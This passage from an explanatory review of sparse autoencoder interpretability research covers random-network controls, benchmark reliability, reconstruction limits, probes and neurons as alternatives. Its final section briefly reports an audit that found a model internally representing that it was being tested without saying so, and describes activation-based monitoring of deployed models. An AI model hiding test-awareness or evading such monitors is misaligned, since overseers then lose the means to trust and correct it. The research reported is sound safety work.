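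The greater consistency of L1 SAEs doesn't show that they are more accurate. Every training run rewards absorbing a general feature or merging two features that occur together, so two L1 SAEs can make the same mistake, such as learning a latent for "dog, unless it is a labrador".

### Random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon. Researchers showed the salmon photographs of people while scanning it. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents gives researchers similar opportunities to find patterns by chance, especially if they show only the best latents.

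Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained transformers. Text itself has structure, and a random network still gives different words different activation vectors. A latent for the word "file" can therefore get a high score in either kind of network.

Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control by shuffling the weights of their trained model. They also got many latents for single words, but couldn't make much sense of the others. The two results are consistent if simple latents receive full credit in the automated scoring, while a human reader notices that the more abstract ones are missing.

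Board games give a clearer answer, because researchers know what a good representation should contain. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from written lists of moves:

| Test | SAE on the trained model | SAE on a random model | Linear probes on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting properties of the board | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Reconstructing the board | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

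The SAE found some of what the model had learned but missed a lot. Probes could recover almost everything from the same activations.

### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE. They worked mainly with a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 latents. In one version, each decoder column started in a random direction, and training could never move it further than a cosine similarity of 0.8 from there. The restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

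| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions held near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test involves edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that Parisians speak French.

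A decoder column that stays near its starting direction can still learn a lot. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large learned component. The encoder could also train freely, and it alone determines when a latent fires. The detection and labelling tests depend on when latents fire, so they provide little evidence about the decoder directions.

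Korznikov and colleagues also fixed the decoder columns completely. With 160 active latents, these SAEs still explained 58% of the variance. A rough calculation shows how random directions can explain so much. Suppose an activation vector is pure noise. One random direction accounts for 1/2,304 of its squared length on average, but each of the 160 best matches out of 73,728 accounts for about ten times as much. Their shares add up to 0.69. After allowing for interference between the directions, a simple one-pass encoder can reconstruct 0.69/1.69, or about 41%, of the vector. Real activations have structure, which makes them easier to reconstruct.

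When the encoder was fixed instead, each latent responded to a random direction. Even so, about 30% of the latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. With 225 active latents, the best single latent for a concept detected it with 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among 73,728 random directions, some will match a concept fairly well by chance.

Shi and colleagues point out that ordinary and restricted SAEs both scored near 0.5 on editing at the two other sites Korznikov and colleagues tested, so the tie in the table rests on one layer. They also note that the gap in detection widened to between 3% and 8% of the ordinary SAE's score when the detector could use five latents instead of one. Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested edits in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They tried to reproduce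 the effect of a different sentence by changing only a few latents. SAEs with fixed random directions did much worse than ordinary ones.

Ordinary training therefore improves the directions, but several popular scores barely reflect the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reaches a similar conclusion about the scores from tests on synthetic data. According to Shi and colleagues, one score ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a detection test, single latents scored above 0.99 even for SAEs whose directions were substantially wrong, with average cosine similarities to the true directions ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

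### What reconstruction leaves out

Squared error makes an SAE prioritize high-variance directions, which aren't always the ones that affect the output. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE that used 593 latents for a single high-variance direction, even though changing that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first word. A version trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for it.

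Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, split the representation of a concept into a sparse combination of directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, and everything else. The sparse part contained only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. An SAE could in principle have a good reconstruction score and still miss most of the sparse part, although the experiment didn't test whether SAEs do.

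Adding latents reduces the missing variance slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as

$$0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might go below it. Possible causes include rare features that have no latent, curved features and activity that isn't sparse at all.

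### Words and meanings

A latent can also respond to one thing but have a label that describes another. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) took words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and compared how strongly each active latent responded to the two meanings. They called a latent sense-blind if its average responses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Depending on the layer, 18–32% of active latents were sense-blind in SAEs on GPT-2, and 19–36% in SAEs on Pythia-410M. An SAE with four times as many latents gave nearly the same result on GPT-2.

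A latent that detects the word "bank", whatever its meaning, isn't necessarily mixed, because it responds to one property of the input. A model probably needs such a detector before it can work out the meaning. A researcher can still go wrong by labeling the latent "finance" after seeing mostly financial examples, or by editing it and expecting to change only one meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa also describe a latent that responds about equally to both meanings of 232 different words and fires on 47.5% of inputs. They think it encodes word form, but a latent that fires on so many different words can't identify any one of them. A simpler reading is that it represents something very general, or nothing that fits a short label. Either way, its automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is wrong.

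### Simpler alternatives

A probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE when researchers can name the concept in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE-based probes with logistic regression on the original activations in four conditions that might favour SAEs: little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of text. Logistic regression did better on average in all four, although SAE-based probes did better on some datasets. Adding SAE latents to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently help. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs weren't competitive with simple methods for detecting concepts or steering models. The simple methods for steering included writing a better prompt.

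Defenders of SAEs can fairly answer that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept nobody has thought of. For example, in OpenAI's work on fine-tuned models, an SAE helped researchers find the relevant direction, which they could then train a probe to monitor.

If a network represented a concept with one feature and the SAE had recovered it, a single latent should detect the concept about as well as a probe does. If the latent does worse, that is some evidence that the concept isn't a single feature or that the SAE hasn't found it. The latent may still be correct, because a probe can combine several true features to detect one human concept.

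Neurons have also become a stronger alternative to latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B directly. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others. Written descriptions distinguished passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is as easy as the one for latents, but Tigges and colleagues also replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, which requires the description to predict roughly how strongly the neuron fires as well as whether it fires.

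In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The essay's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative extremes separately, is that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between weak and strong activations, and on what counts as one thing.

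That line matters a lot here, since Bricken and colleagues included weak activations because looking only at strong ones can hide mixing. The newer models are also much larger than their one-layer model. The results therefore weaken the argument that a learned dictionary is necessary because neurons are unreadable, but they don't overturn the 2023 ratings. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are mixed.

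### Current practice

Interpretability teams now put less emphasis on finding a complete list of units. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. It used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

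Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Researchers also have to investigate real incidents, which often means working out what a model represented internally when it acted. A partial tool can help with both, even if its units aren't the ones the network itself uses.

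Some newer tools have no sparse latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards reconstruction, as in an SAE, and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools that translate activity into text to monitor its deployed models, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

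Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts in a model's middle layers by measuring how small changes in activity affect the words the model is likely to produce. Anthropic published an improved version in October 2026. SAEs are still used alongside these methods. In June 2026, Anthropic called them a valuable tool and presented a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.
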